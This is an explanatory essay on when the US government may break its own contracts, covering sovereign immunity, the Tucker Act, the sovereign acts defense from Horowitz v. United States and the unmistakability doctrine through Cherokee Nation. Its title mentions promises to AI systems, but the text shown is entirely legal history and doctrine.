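# The sovereign acts and unmistakability doctrines: when the US government can break its own contracts, and what that means for promises to AI systems

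## The US government as a party to contracts and as a lawmaker

The United States government lends, buys, insures and hires by contract, as companies do. It also makes the law, and a later law can conflict with an earlier promise. Two doctrines deal with that conflict. Under the sovereign acts defense, the government is not liable as a contractor when its own public and general act obstructs performance. The unmistakability doctrine is a rule of interpretation under which a contract surrenders sovereign power only if its terms do so unmistakably. Both doctrines depart from ordinary contract law, and they matter only once the government has consented to be sued.

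A dispute over rural housing shows how the conflict arises. The Department of Agriculture's Farmers Home Administration made low-interest loans to developers who agreed to house elderly people and families of low or middle income. The loans ordinarily ran for 40 or 50 years, and while a loan lasted the owner had to accept limits on tenants, rents and profit. The promissory notes allowed early repayment "at any time at the option of Borrower", which released the owner from the program and its restrictions, and many owners repaid early. Congress, worried about the supply of cheap rural housing, passed the Emergency Low Income Housing Preservation Act, which took effect in February 1988 and covered loans made before December 21, 1979. The act required the agency to try to sign the owner up for at least 20 more years of low-income use before accepting early repayment. If that failed, the owner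 generally had to offer the building to a nonprofit or a public agency at an appraised price, and the agency could accept repayment only if no such buyer came forward within 180 days.

Borrowers could no longer repay at will, although the statute did not ban early repayment entirely. Congress had imposed a similar restriction in 1979 and lifted it for existing loans a year later, so it overrode the notes' repayment terms twice within nine years. The owners sued, and their case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Franconia Associates et al. v. United States* (2002). If a private bank had made the loans, it would clearly have been the other party. Here an agency signed the notes and Congress changed the law, and both act as the United States.

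### Consent to suit

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. This rule, called sovereign immunity, came to America with the English common law and still applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote in 2025 that suits against the federal government are "available by grace and not by right".

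The government was slow to consent to being sued over contracts. Until 1855 a person with a money claim against it had to petition Congress. Dichio, Strother and Williams (2022), in *To Render Prompt Justice*, found that by 1832 Congress was setting aside every Friday and Saturday of its sessions for private claims. President Fillmore complained in 1850 that the delays often amounted to a denial of justice. Many members of Congress doubted that they could constitutionally let another body pay claimants out of the Treasury. According to Dichio and colleagues, members gradually gave up those doubts because of the workload, not because of a new theory of the state.

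Even then, Congress gave up its control over claims gradually. The Court of Claims, created in 1855, could at first only report its findings and draft bills for payment, which Congress could decline to pass. Lincoln told Congress in 1861 that a government owed its citizens judgment against itself just as it owed them judgment against each other (quoted in The Federal Lawyer, 2007). In 1863 Congress let the court issue its own decisions, but the Secretary of the Treasury could still review them before any money was paid. For that reason, the Supreme Court refused in 1865 to hear appeals from the court, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Congress repealed the Treasury's power of review in 1866, which allowed the Court of Claims to issue final judgments.

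The Tucker Act of 1887 widened the court's jurisdiction and remains the government's main consent to being sued over contracts. Its current text covers claims that rest on the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or "any express or implied contract with the United States". In 1982 Congress abolished the old court, moved its judges to the new Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, and set up a new trial court, called the Court of Federal Claims since 1992. Contract claims for more than $10,000 must start there, while smaller ones may also be brought in a federal district court. Dichio and colleagues put the claims before the court at an average of $80.6 billion a year in fiscal years 2014 to 2019, and its awards at $759 million a year. The awards were a little under one percent of the amount claimed, though claimants can ask for any sum.

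The remedy a plaintiff can seek often depends on the court. The Court of Federal Claims usually cannot order the government to perform a contract, because the Tucker Act gives it no general power to compel or forbid action. The Act does allow injunctions in disputes over how an agency awards a contract, and some other orders, such as restoring an employee to a post or correcting a record. District courts have broader power to issue orders when they review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful action by federal agencies. But that Act does not authorize damages, and its consent to suit does not apply where another statute impliedly rules out the relief the plaintiff wants.

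The main dispute since 2025 has been over which court can hear these claims. That year the Trump administration began cancelling grants on a large scale, and recipients asked district courts to restore them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court paused one district court's order, reasoning that an order to pay money due under a grant probably enforces a contract and so belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. In August 2025 the Justices split in a case about medical research grants, and Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. The Court concluded that requests to reinstate the grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but that a challenge to the policy behind the cancellations could stay in the district court. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have struggled to reconcile these brief, preliminary orders with older precedent.

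Which court should hear challenges to grant terminations is still unsettled. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*. *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that this leaves free-speech claims in the district courts of the western states and contract claims in the Court of Federal Claims. Another petition, *Zeldin v. Climate United Fund*, concerns climate grants under a statute that Congress has since repealed. It raises the same question about courts, and also whether the repealed statute can still support an order protecting the grants. The Court had not acted on it by December 3, 2026 (Johansson, *EPA climate grants*, 2026).

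### Breach, remedies and excuse

A party breaches a contract when it fails, without a legal excuse, to perform its contractual duties when they are due. A party that announces in advance that it will not perform repudiates the contract, and the other side can either treat the announcement as a breach and sue at once or wait until performance is due.

The housing owners' case depended on this distinction. They sued in 1997, more than nine years after the 1988 statute, and the law allows six years for a claim against the United States. The Federal Circuit held that the government had broken its promise on the day the statute passed, so the owners had sued too late. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the notes required the government to accept early repayment when a borrower offered it. The statute was a repudiation, and the breach would occur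 when a borrower offered the money and the agency refused it. The government argued that a statute is different because the officials who administer the loans cannot lawfully change their minds. Congress can, however, and it had done so with these same loans in 1980. The Court ruled only on the time limit. It assumed for the sake of argument that the notes gave an absolute right to repay early, and it did not decide whether the owners should win.

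An owner who won could in principle get either damages or specific performance. Damages are money, ordinarily enough to leave the injured party as well off as if the promise had been kept. For the owners, that would be roughly the value of leaving the program on time. Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised, which here means accepting the repayment and releasing the property. Courts normally award damages and order specific performance only when money is a poor substitute.

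Once a new law forbids the promised act, a court will not order specific performance, because that would require a party to break the law, but it may still award damages. Justice David Souter relied on this point in the plurality opinion (the leading opinion when no single opinion has a majority) in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a U.S. Supreme Court case about promises to savings institutions. He cited Corbin's, a standard treatise, for the rule that a party whose performance has become illegal may still owe damages, for example because it took on the risk that the law would change.

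Whether the government owes damages in a given case depends on the impossibility defense. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1917 that anyone who makes a contract takes the risk, within limits, of being unable to carry it out. To be excused, a party must show that the event that prevented performance contradicted a basic assumption both sides made when they agreed to the contract, and that neither the contract's wording nor the circumstances make the party liable anyway. A change in the law is a familiar example. If a dealer agrees to ship grain abroad and the government then bans grain exports, the dealer will normally be excused, unless the contract put the risk of a ban on the dealer.

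A further condition is that a party cannot normally rely on an obstacle it created itself, and this is the one that causes difficulty when the party is a government. A landlord who agrees to let a hall for a concert and then knocks the hall down has made performance impossible, but still owes damages.

Applying the same reasoning to the housing loans gives an unattractive result whether Congress and the Farmers Home Administration count as one party or two. If they are one party, the United States created its own obstacle and can never use a change in federal law as a defense, even when the law is aimed at the whole country and only incidentally affects one of its contracts. The government would then be worse off than a private lender under the same statute. If they are two parties, the agency can point to Congress as the dealer points to the export ban, and the government can get out of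 any contract it regrets by passing a law. The sovereign acts defense, which the Supreme Court stated in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), is an attempt to avoid both results.

### Whether one legislature can bind the next

The contract problem stems from an older constitutional problem, which is whether a legislature can bind its successors. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". He reasoned that the legislature is the sovereign power, always of equal authority, and has no superior on earth. An earlier Parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior. On this view, later legislatures are not bound by a statute that forbids its own repeal or by a promise that they will leave some matter alone.

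For ordinary legislation, American courts accept the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next, but the argument for it is weaker in America than in England. No higher law limited Parliament, while an American legislature is subject to a constitution, which can make some of its acts binding on later legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality in *Winstar* said the rule had always lived "in some tension" with this constitutional power.

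The tension arose in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), after the Georgia legislature granted land and a later legislature tried to take the grants back. Chief Justice John Marshall conceded Blackstone's principle that one legislature can repeal what another has passed and cannot limit the powers of its successors. But he distinguished a law from what people had done under it. A legislature may repeal the statute that authorized a land grant, but the grant has already happened, and "a succeeding legislature cannot undo it". Marshall gave two grounds for this. Taking away vested rights might exceed legislative power altogether. The federal Constitution's Contract Clause also forbids states to pass any law impairing the obligation of contracts, and Marshall read it to cover a state's own contracts as well as those between private people.

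The second ground, the Contract Clause, was firmer and gave people who had contracts with a state a specific provision to invoke. But the clause restrains only the states, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1984, and the Constitution has no matching clause for Congress. Someone who holds a federal promise therefore needs protection from another source.

The closest equivalent is the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking property without just compensation or depriving anyone of it without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the amendment to a federal contract in *Lynch v. United States* (1934). During the First World War, the government had sold life and disability insurance to servicemen, who paid monthly premiums. In March 1933, during the Depression, Congress passed the Economy Act, and thirteen words in a long section about veterans' benefits repealed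 all laws on one class of these policies. Two beneficiaries sued the next month, and the lower courts dismissed their cases.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that pensions are gratuities, which Congress may reduce or withdraw at any time, but that the policies were contracts, and valid contracts are property. Congress had no power to annul them merely to save money. Brandeis allowed that annulment might be justified under the federal police power "or some other paramount power", but the government had not claimed this.

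*Lynch* is a strong precedent for anyone with a federal contract, but it leaves one large gap. In the same opinion, Brandeis held that the government's consent to be sued is not part of the contract. Congress may withdraw that consent at any time, even if the other side has paid for it, and the contractual right then survives with no court to enforce it. The beneficiaries in *Lynch* avoided this result only because Brandeis read the 1933 repeal as an attempt to abolish the right itself and refused to rewrite it as a withdrawal of the remedy. The Tucker Act, which allows contract suits against the government, has stood since 1887. That history is reassuring, but Congress is free to repeal the Act. The *Winstar* plurality, discussing *Lynch* and a companion case from 1935, accepted that Congress has "some capacity" to bind later Congresses by creating vested rights, but admitted that the extent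 of that capacity "remains somewhat obscure".

*Lynch* also states the usual starting point, which is that when the United States enters into a contract, the law that applies between private individuals generally governs its rights and duties. The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in *Franconia*, where it treated a government that has waived its immunity and does business with its citizens much like a party that never had immunity. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and most of the litigation has been about how broad they are. Unlike a private party, the United States can repeal its own debts and bar its creditors from suing, within limits that the courts have never fully defined. This raises the question of whether it can bind itself at all, which now also arises for promises that the government might make to AI systems.

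## The sovereign acts defense and Horowitz v. United States

The Supreme Court stated the sovereign acts defense in 1925, but the Court of Claims had already worked it out in three decisions that Judge Charles Nott wrote between 1865 and 1875. The claimants had supplied rations, surveys and mules to the government in the years around the Civil War, and each complained that Congress or the army had cost them money.

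### Rations, surveys and mules

In *Deming v. United States* (1865), a Court of Claims case, the claimant had contracted to supply daily rations to the Marine Corps in 1861 and made a similar contract for 1862. In August 1861 Congress put an additional duty on some of the goods in the rations. In February 1862 it passed the Legal Tender Act, which made paper notes lawful money, and his costs rose again. He delivered the rations at a loss and then claimed $3,558.48, arguing that Congress had in effect imposed new conditions on his contracts. He accepted that the Legal Tender Act was constitutional.

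Nott thought the claim plausible but mistaken. He wrote that a general law affects a government contract as it affects similar contracts between citizens, and that the claimant was wrong to treat the law as an evasion of his own contract. If the supplier had sold the same rations to a private buyer, he could not have sued that buyer over a duty raised by Congress. The United States as a contractor was therefore "not responsible for the United States as a lawgiver". The case is an easy one for the rule because a supplier who agrees to a fixed price ordinarily bears any rise in costs, and the Marine Corps had broken no promise.

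In *Jones v. United States* (1865), the Court of Claims extended the rule from statutes to executive acts. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs had hired two civil engineers, Jones and Brown, to survey districts described in treaties with the Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole nations. The government then withdrew its troops from military posts in the region, contrary to the treaties. The surveyors finished the job and received the full price, but they sought another $24,026.09 because, they said, the withdrawal had hindered their work. Nott refused to award damages for the withdrawal. He also told later courts to test such claims by imagining a private citizen or company as the contracting party in the government's place and asking whether the claim would succeed. If a company had hired the surveyors, it would not have owed them damages for the army's withdrawal.

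The court accepted another of the surveyors' complaints in principle. The Commissioner had appointed an astronomer to fix the points from which they ran their lines, and had allowed him an extra month of observations at the 100th meridian. Nott said that the government should reimburse the surveyors for any delay it had caused there. The government could thus be liable for how an official managed the contract, though not for moving its troops. But the only evidence that the astronomer had used the extra month came from one of the claimants, and the court held that it could not consider a claimant's testimony in his own case.

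*Wilson v. United States*, decided by the Court of Claims in 1875, is a harder case for the rule. In 1864, Wilson contracted with the Quartermaster-General, the army's chief supply officer, to deliver a large number of mules in Washington. His agents brought them from Kentucky and reached the edge of the city just as Confederate forces under General Jubal Early threatened to capture it. Guards turned them back because the military governor had forbidden anyone to approach the defenses. The agents explained that the mules were for the army and asked to send one man in to get an order from the Quartermaster-General. The guards refused, and the enemy captured the mules, some of which Wilson never recovered. The Quartermaster-General still made him supply the full number.

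Nott accepted that Wilson had done everything he reasonably could and that only the army had stopped him from performing, but he dismissed the claim. Neither the Quartermaster-General nor any other contracting official had interfered with the delivery. The military governor had no part in the contract, and his order applied to everyone, so it affected Wilson "precisely as though he had contracted with any private corporation". Nott added that the owner of goods normally bears the loss if an enemy captures them on the way, so Wilson could at most have claimed the expenses of the delay.

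### The silk sale

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Horowitz v. United States* (1925) arose after the First World War, when the army's Ordnance Department was selling off Habutai silk, a light Japanese fabric. On December 20, 1919, Horowitz, who lived in New York, submitted a bid to the department's salvage board there. An official agreed that Horowitz could resell the silk before he finished paying for it, and that the government would ship it from Washington within a day or two of receiving his instructions. The board approved the sale on December 22, and Horowitz paid part of the price. On January 30, 1920, he resold the silk to a New York company. On February 16, he paid the balance and told the board to ship the silk to that company at once by freight. Two days later, the board told him that it had ordered the shipment.

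The price of silk in New York then fell steeply. On March 4 Horowitz learned that his silk was still in Washington. The U.S. Railroad Administration, the federal agency that had run the railroads since the war, had embargoed silk freight before March 1. The government later sent the silk by express, and it arrived on about March 12. The company refused it because prices had fallen, and Horowitz had to sell it for $10,811.84 less than the company had agreed to pay.

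He sued for that sum under the Tucker Act. The government filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that the facts he alleged, even if true, would not entitle him to anything. The Court of Claims dismissed the suit on that basis in 1923, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on March 9, 1925. No court heard evidence, so the opinion's account of the sale is Horowitz's own.

Justice Edward Sanford assumed that there was a valid contract for prompt shipment, but held that the United States, when sued as a contractor, is not liable if its "public and general acts as a sovereign" obstruct the performance of a particular contract. He added almost no reasoning of his own, but cited the three Court of Claims cases, quoted a long passage from *Jones*, and said that the lower court was correct.

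The government acts both as a contractor and as a sovereign, and a court hearing a claim against it as contractor does not hold it liable for what it did as sovereign. The sovereign act must be public and general, so the defense is limited to acts that affect the government's contract only as they affect other people's. This keeps the government from legislating its way out of a contract. Morgan (1992) points out in *The Sovereign Acts Doctrine in the Law of Government Contracts* that the defense is separate from sovereign immunity, because it defeats a claim that Congress has already allowed the court to hear.

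Sanford treated the older decisions as settling the matter, but he did not discuss how Horowitz's claim differed from them. In the cases about rations, surveys and mules, contractors wanted compensation because the government's act had made their own work costlier or had stopped it. In *Horowitz* the government itself had failed to do what it had promised, and it used the embargo as an excuse. Nott's principle is broad enough to cover both situations, but his examples are much more convincing for the first, since a private buyer owes a supplier nothing for a new tax, whereas a private seller who ships late normally has to justify the delay.

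Sanford also ended his quotation from *Jones* just before Nott told courts to put a private party in the government's place. He kept the general statement that the United States is liable only within the same limits as any other defendant. He did not apply Nott's method to the silk, although the facts suggest that doing so might have mattered.

### Freight and express

The embargo covered silk sent by freight, but Horowitz complained in the petition that the government had failed to ship the silk "either by express or freight" before March 4. The silk eventually went by express, and the embargo does not obviously explain why the government didn't use express sooner.

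The Court of Claims gave a partial answer in *Horowitz v. United States* (1923). Horowitz had told the government how to send the silk, and the government tried in good faith to follow his directions until the embargo stopped it. If its duty was to ship by freight, the embargo prevented it from doing so, and the government did not have to choose a different and perhaps more expensive service for him. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the point even more briefly, saying that Horowitz's petition attributed the delay to the embargo and did not challenge the embargo's "effect in delaying the shipment".

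This reading of the petition is defensible, because Horowitz had pleaded the embargo as the cause of his loss, but it doesn't explain the board's silence or its delay in shipping. The board told him on February 18 that it had ordered the shipment, and on his account he learned about the embargo only on March 4. If the board had told him promptly, he could have asked for shipment by express while the price was still falling. Keeping quiet about a stalled shipment is not a public and general act. The government had also promised to ship within a day or two of his instructions, and the petition said only that the embargo began before March 1. If it began in the last days of February, the silk was already late by then.

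The method from *Jones* can be applied by imagining that a private warehouse in Washington had sold the silk. A court might well excuse the warehouse for not using freight during the embargo, but would be less likely to excuse two weeks of silence or a delay that began before the embargo. *Horowitz* is therefore weak authority on causation, although it is firm authority for the rule. Later tribunals had to consider such questions more closely. According to Morgan, the government can be liable even when it has acted as a sovereign, depending on factors such as the cause of the loss, the duty to disclose information and whether another course of action was available.

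### What "public and general" meant

The early opinions never define "public and general", but the acts they considered all applied to people whether or not they had a contract with the government. Everyone approaching Washington's defenses in *Wilson* met the same guards, and the embargo in *Horowitz* applied to anyone sending silk by freight. An act did not have to cover the whole country or every kind of business. The military governor's order in *Wilson* concerned the defenses of one city, the troops in *Jones* left one region, and the embargo in *Horowitz* covered a single commodity.

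The Court of Claims stated the idea more directly in a wartime case, *Gothwaite v. United States* (1944). In April 1942, a contractor agreed to build heating, water and sewer lines for the Veterans' Administration at Fort Howard, Maryland. Regulations of the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, delayed his supplies, and he sued for the cost of the delays. The court dismissed the suit without a trial because the Board was using powers that Congress had given the President, in an act "of a general and public character affecting all persons situated similarly to plaintiff".

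That formula does not require the government to treat everyone alike. The statute in *Gothwaite* allowed the President to give contractors on defense work priority over others, which meant that some contractors would have to wait. The formula was still met because the contractor's priority did not depend on a decision about his own contract. His case was also weak because Congress had passed the statute two weeks before he signed, so he could have allowed for shortages in his price or schedule. The court did not rely on that point.

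The three oil companies in the Court of Claims' *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1978) would have found it harder to plan for what happened to them. In 1968 they paid the Department of the Interior $38,380,032 for a lease in the Santa Barbara Channel, off California, that gave them the right to build drilling platforms. The lease was subject to the statute on offshore drilling and to the department's lawful and reasonable regulations. In January 1969 a well on the neighboring tract blew out and caused a massive oil spill. The department suspended drilling in the channel and reviewed its procedures. It then approved the companies' first platform, Hillhouse, but in September 1971 Secretary of the Interior Rogers Morton refused a permit for their second, Henry, because of "overriding environmental conditions".

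Every subordinate official in Morton's department who made a recommendation had favored the permit, and the department's environmental study had found no obstacle to it. More than a year after the refusal, when the companies had already sued, Morton issued a list of six reasons. The court found that the government already knew about four of them, including the effects on fishing and the view, when it granted the lease. The other two were the risk of a spill and the limits of clean-up equipment, but nothing in the record showed dangers that the parties had not anticipated in 1968, so the refusal was a breach.

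In *Sun Oil Co. v. United States* (1981), the government argued that it had acted as a sovereign. The Court of Claims held that refusing one permit was not a public and general act, because Morton had directed it "principally and primarily at plaintiffs' contractual right" to install a platform. The court said the same of the decisions about Hillhouse, but the companies lost that part of their claim because it was reasonable for the department to take its time after a major spill. Even when the sovereign acts defense fails, then, the claimant must still prove a breach. The three companies received judgments totaling $13 million.

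*Sun Oil* should be treated with some caution as a precedent, because a trial judge wrote the opinion and the full court adopted it after the government failed to file objections. Its reasoning is still a natural reading of the older cases. Morton had a public purpose, protecting the coast, and so did the military governor in *Wilson*. But the governor turned everyone away, while Morton refused a particular platform to the companies that had paid for the right to build it.

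A harder case would have arisen if Congress had passed one of the bills introduced after the spill to end all drilling in the channel. Such a law would have looked general, but in the federal part of the channel it would have affected only companies that held leases from the government. Comparing the government with a private lessor would have helped little, because no private party leases out the federal seabed. The 1988 statute on rural housing loans poses a similar problem, because it restricted the repayment of loans that the government itself had made. The early cases do not settle whether a court should look at a law's wording, its purpose or the people it actually affects. The Supreme Court returned to that question in *Winstar* in 1996.

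Specialists have disagreed about how predictable the cases are. According to Morgan, Peter Latham wrote in 1975 that one could identify protected acts "with substantial certainty", while the leading textbook of 1980, by Ralph Nash and John Cibinic, described the cases as unpredictable and sometimes found precedents for both sides. Morgan concluded that the doctrine is a rule courts can apply, rather than just a label they attach to a result. *Horowitz* gives the sceptics some support, because Sanford never explained why an embargo on silk freight was public and general. He did not need to, since Horowitz had not argued otherwise.

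### The English alternative

Four years before *Horowitz*, England's King's Bench Division gave a more drastic answer to a similar conflict in *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921). According to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, the British government assured a shipping company from neutral Sweden during the First World War that its ship could leave a British port if it landed a cargo there. The authorities then refused to let the ship go, and the company sued for breach of contract.

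Mr Justice Rowlatt held that there was no contract to breach. The Crown (the government, in English law) could bind itself by a commercial contract, but it could not "fetter its future executive action", which had to depend on the needs of the community when the question arose. Assurances about a ship's movements in wartime concerned the welfare of the state, so the company had only an expression of intention, not an enforceable promise.

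Sanford assumed that Horowitz's contract was valid and considered whether the government's later act excused it from performing, while Rowlatt looked at the subject of the promise. Swapping their tests would probably change the result in both cases. The British authorities promised to release a particular ship and then detained it. The detention looks like an act aimed at the promise itself, and under the American test it would not count as public and general unless the authorities were enforcing a rule that also covered other ships. The sale of surplus silk was an ordinary commercial contract of the kind Rowlatt thought the Crown could make, so his principle alone would not have excused the late shipment.

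The American approach better protects someone who holds a government promise about a public matter, because the promise remains binding until a general act interferes with it. It also gives the government a reason to deal honestly with its contractors, since it cannot escape a contract by declaring the subject too important for one. The English approach has the advantage of warning people beforehand that courts will not enforce certain assurances, although a shipowner in 1918 could hardly have known where the line fell between a commercial contract and a matter of the welfare of the state.

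### Equal treatment and its limits

Morgan identifies two purposes behind the sovereign acts defense: to leave the government free to govern, and to treat its contractors no better and no worse than people who contract with private parties. Nott relied mainly on equal treatment. He wrote in *Jones* that contractors injured by sovereign acts "gain nothing by having the United States as their defendants". If *Deming* had been decided the other way, everyone who sold to the government would have had free insurance against changes in the law, while those who sold the same goods to a grocer bore the risk themselves. This would also have discouraged legislation, because the government would have had to compensate every supplier whose costs rose with a new duty, safety rule or wartime restriction.

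The objection is that a private contractor cannot pass a law excusing itself from performance, and normally could not rely on any other obstacle it had created. Nott's substitution avoids this difficulty by assuming that Congress and the army are third parties. They are third parties once a company takes the government's place in the contract, so the company is not responsible for what they do. But the dispute is about whether they are third parties when the United States is a party to the contract. The assumption looks most artificial in *Wilson*, where one army officer had ordered the mules and another officer's guards turned them away.

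One reply is that the government is too large to be a single party in practice. Morgan quotes a 1959 Court of Claims decision observing that no department can know what all the others will do. This helps explain why an ordnance board should not be held responsible for every decision of the railroad agency. It is less persuasive where Congress authorizes a class of contracts and later changes the law on the same subject, because Congress then knows what the government has promised.

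The requirement of a public and general act is a better reply. Congress is unlikely to raise a duty on food throughout the country to save money on the Marine Corps' rations, and if it did, voters would pay the same duty and could object. Sharing the burden with the public therefore gives contractors some protection against a government that merely wants to escape a bad bargain. That protection weakens as more of the burden falls on the government's own contractors, and if they alone bear it, the argument from equal treatment no longer applies.

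Even when an act is truly general, *Horowitz* protects the government more than equal treatment with private parties would justify. A private seller stopped by an embargo must still satisfy the impossibility defense, which fails if the seller accepted the risk, but Sanford did not ask whether the United States had accepted it. Someone who deals with the government might therefore ask it to promise to pay if the law changes, or not to change the law at all. A separate question is how clearly the government must state such a promise before a court will enforce it.

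## The unmistakability doctrine and two related limits on government promises

In *Horowitz* the Supreme Court assumed that the government had promised prompt shipment, and then excused it from keeping the promise. The unmistakability doctrine applies earlier, when a court decides what the government promised. Unless the contract unmistakably surrenders a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, the government keeps that power and breaks no promise by using it, so it needs no excuse.

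The difference affects what each side has to prove. To use the sovereign acts defense, the government must show that its act was public and general. Under the unmistakability doctrine, the claimant must point to contract language that surrenders sovereign power, and courts have paid much less attention to how general the later act was.

Courts ordinarily resolve disputes over a contract's meaning by choosing the reading that the evidence better supports. The unmistakability doctrine sets a higher standard, so a court may conclude that the government probably promised not to use a power and still refuse to enforce the promise. Justice Souter pointed out in his plurality opinion in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) that the doctrine would be unnecessary if it didn't set a higher standard. A claimant already loses when ordinary interpretation finds no promise.

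### Bank charters and a rival bridge

The doctrine began with companies that tried to hold states to the charters they had granted. A charter was the legislative grant that created a company and set out its powers. After *Fletcher v. Peck*, the Contract Clause protected a state's own contracts, so a company whose charter was a contract could argue that a later law impaired that contract. These companies wanted the courts to invalidate the later law, not award damages.

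An early example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Providence Bank v. Billings* (1830). Rhode Island chartered the Providence Bank in 1791 with the ordinary powers of a bank. In 1822 it taxed every bank in the state except the Bank of the United States, which had a federal charter. The Providence Bank refused to pay, and the county sheriff, Alpheus Billings, seized the amount of the tax from the bank.

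Nobody denied that the charter was a contract, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Constitution protected it as fully as a contract between two individuals. The bank argued that the charter must include a tax exemption, because a state that could tax a bank could destroy it and so defeat the charter. According to the encyclopedia entry *Providence Bank v. Billings 4 Peters 514 (1830)*, Chief Justice Marshall answered that a charter gives a company no rights beyond its express provisions. Rhode Island had made no express promise about taxes, so the bank had to pay.

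The Court took the same approach to competition in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837). Massachusetts had chartered a company to run a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and later chartered a second bridge close by. The first company claimed that its charter implied a promise not to authorize a rival. The Court refused to read such a promise into the charter, even though the new bridge threatened to make the charter nearly worthless.

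A bank with better terms won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson Branch Bank v. Skelly* (1862). Under section 60 of an 1845 Ohio act that incorporated the State Bank of Ohio and other banks, the banks paid an amount that the legislature had declared to be in lieu of all other taxation. Ohio later taxed them anyway, and its supreme court held that section 60 was not a contract. Justice James Wayne wrote that that holding contradicted the U.S. Supreme Court's uniform decisions on the subject, and the Court enforced the exemption.

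*Jefferson Branch Bank* is also the source of a much-quoted version of the rule, that a state surrenders a sovereign power only "in terms too plain to be mistaken". The bank in that case met the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court added that a state may contract not to use its taxing power, or to use it only within certain limits. A company could therefore get a tax exemption if it persuaded the legislature to put it in writing.

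### Three modern cases

Between 1982 and 1987 the Supreme Court extended the rule from the states to an Indian tribe and to the United States. *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982) involved a tribe in northwestern New Mexico that had leased reservation land to oil and gas companies since 1953 in return for cash bonuses, rents and royalties. A typical lease lasted as long as the wells produced in paying quantities. In 1976 the Tribe, with the approval of the Department of the Interior, introduced a severance tax (a tax on extracted minerals) of 29 cents per barrel of oil and five cents per million British thermal units of gas.

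The leases did not mention such a tax. The 21 lessees won an injunction against it in federal court, but the court of appeals reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the tax by six votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the lessees had confused the Tribe's role as their commercial partner with its role as a sovereign. The Tribe had sold them the right to extract oil for a royalty as a partner, but as a sovereign it could still tax them to help pay for police and other services. He refused to infer from a lease's silence that the Tribe had given up its power to tax. Because the leases ran until the oil was gone, that inference would have exempted the lessees until then, however much the Tribe spent on services for them.

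Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, traced the Tribe's power to tax outsiders to its power to keep them off its land. In his view, the Tribe had to set its conditions when it let the companies in and could not add a tax afterwards. This makes some commercial sense, because a company decides what to pay for a lease after estimating its other costs, and a tax that the lessor adds later has much the same effect as a higher royalty. The tax also applied only to oil and gas from tribal land, so it fell on the Tribe's own lessees. If the United States had been the lessor and had relied on the sovereign acts defense, it might have struggled to show that such a tax was public and general. The Court did not have to consider that, because the leases contained no promise about taxes for the Tribe to break.

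The contract in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1986) did deal with the disputed subject. When Congress created Social Security in 1935, it left out state and local employees, mainly because it was unsure it could tax their employers. From 1950 it let states join by agreement and leave on two years' notice. California signed in 1951, and its agreement repeated the statute's exit terms. By the early 1980s many public employers were leaving, at a cost Congress put at between $500 million and $1 billion a year. In April 1983 Congress abolished the right to leave, even for employers that had already given notice. By then California had filed notices for 71 local bodies with about 34,000 employees.

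California sued to block enforcement of the new law. Several public agencies also sued, claiming that Congress had taken their contract rights without compensation. The district court agreed that the right to leave was property. It reasoned that the only rational compensation would be a refund of the contributions the agencies had to keep making. Refunds would have defeated the law's purpose, which was to rescue Social Security's finances, so the court declared the law unconstitutional instead.

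The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Lewis Powell's narrower ground was that the 1935 act had reserved to Congress the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision", and California's agreement stated that it conformed to the act. He also relied on the wider rule from *Merrion* that a government's contracts remain subject to its later legislation unless it surrenders that power in unmistakable terms. He distinguished *Lynch*, the veterans' insurance case, because the veterans had paid premiums for their policies, whereas California had given nothing in particular for its exit clause and could not bargain over it.

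California's clause was clear about the right to leave, but it did not address Congress's power to change the law on leaving, which was the issue. A promise of some treatment under the law is therefore weaker than a promise to keep the law as it is. The Ohio bank did not have this problem, because the state had promised not to use its taxing power. *Bowen* is a less reliable guide for someone who negotiated and paid for a federal promise under a statute with no reservation clause. In the same opinion, Powell repeated that the federal government can make contracts that confer vested rights and must then honor them.

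In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma* (1987), the Cherokee Nation sought only money. It owned part of the bed of the Arkansas River under treaties and an 1838 document that the U.S. Department of Justice, arguing for the government, described as a patent (a government deed). The Supreme Court had confirmed the title in 1970. Meanwhile, the government was building a navigation channel, approved by Congress in 1946, from the Mississippi to Catoosa, Oklahoma. The work damaged the Nation's sand and gravel deposits. Congress refused to pay for them but passed an act allowing the Nation to sue.

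The government relied on its navigational servitude, a right to improve navigable rivers without compensating the owners of the riverbeds. The Nation replied that the United States had not reserved this right when it granted the land. The Nation won in the district court and, on different reasoning, in the court of appeals, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that every owner of a riverbed holds it subject to the servitude, and that the government had not unmistakably surrendered the servitude in the treaties. He also quoted the Nation's brief from the earlier case, in which its lawyers had argued that the government's power over the river would be "precisely the same" whoever owned the bed.

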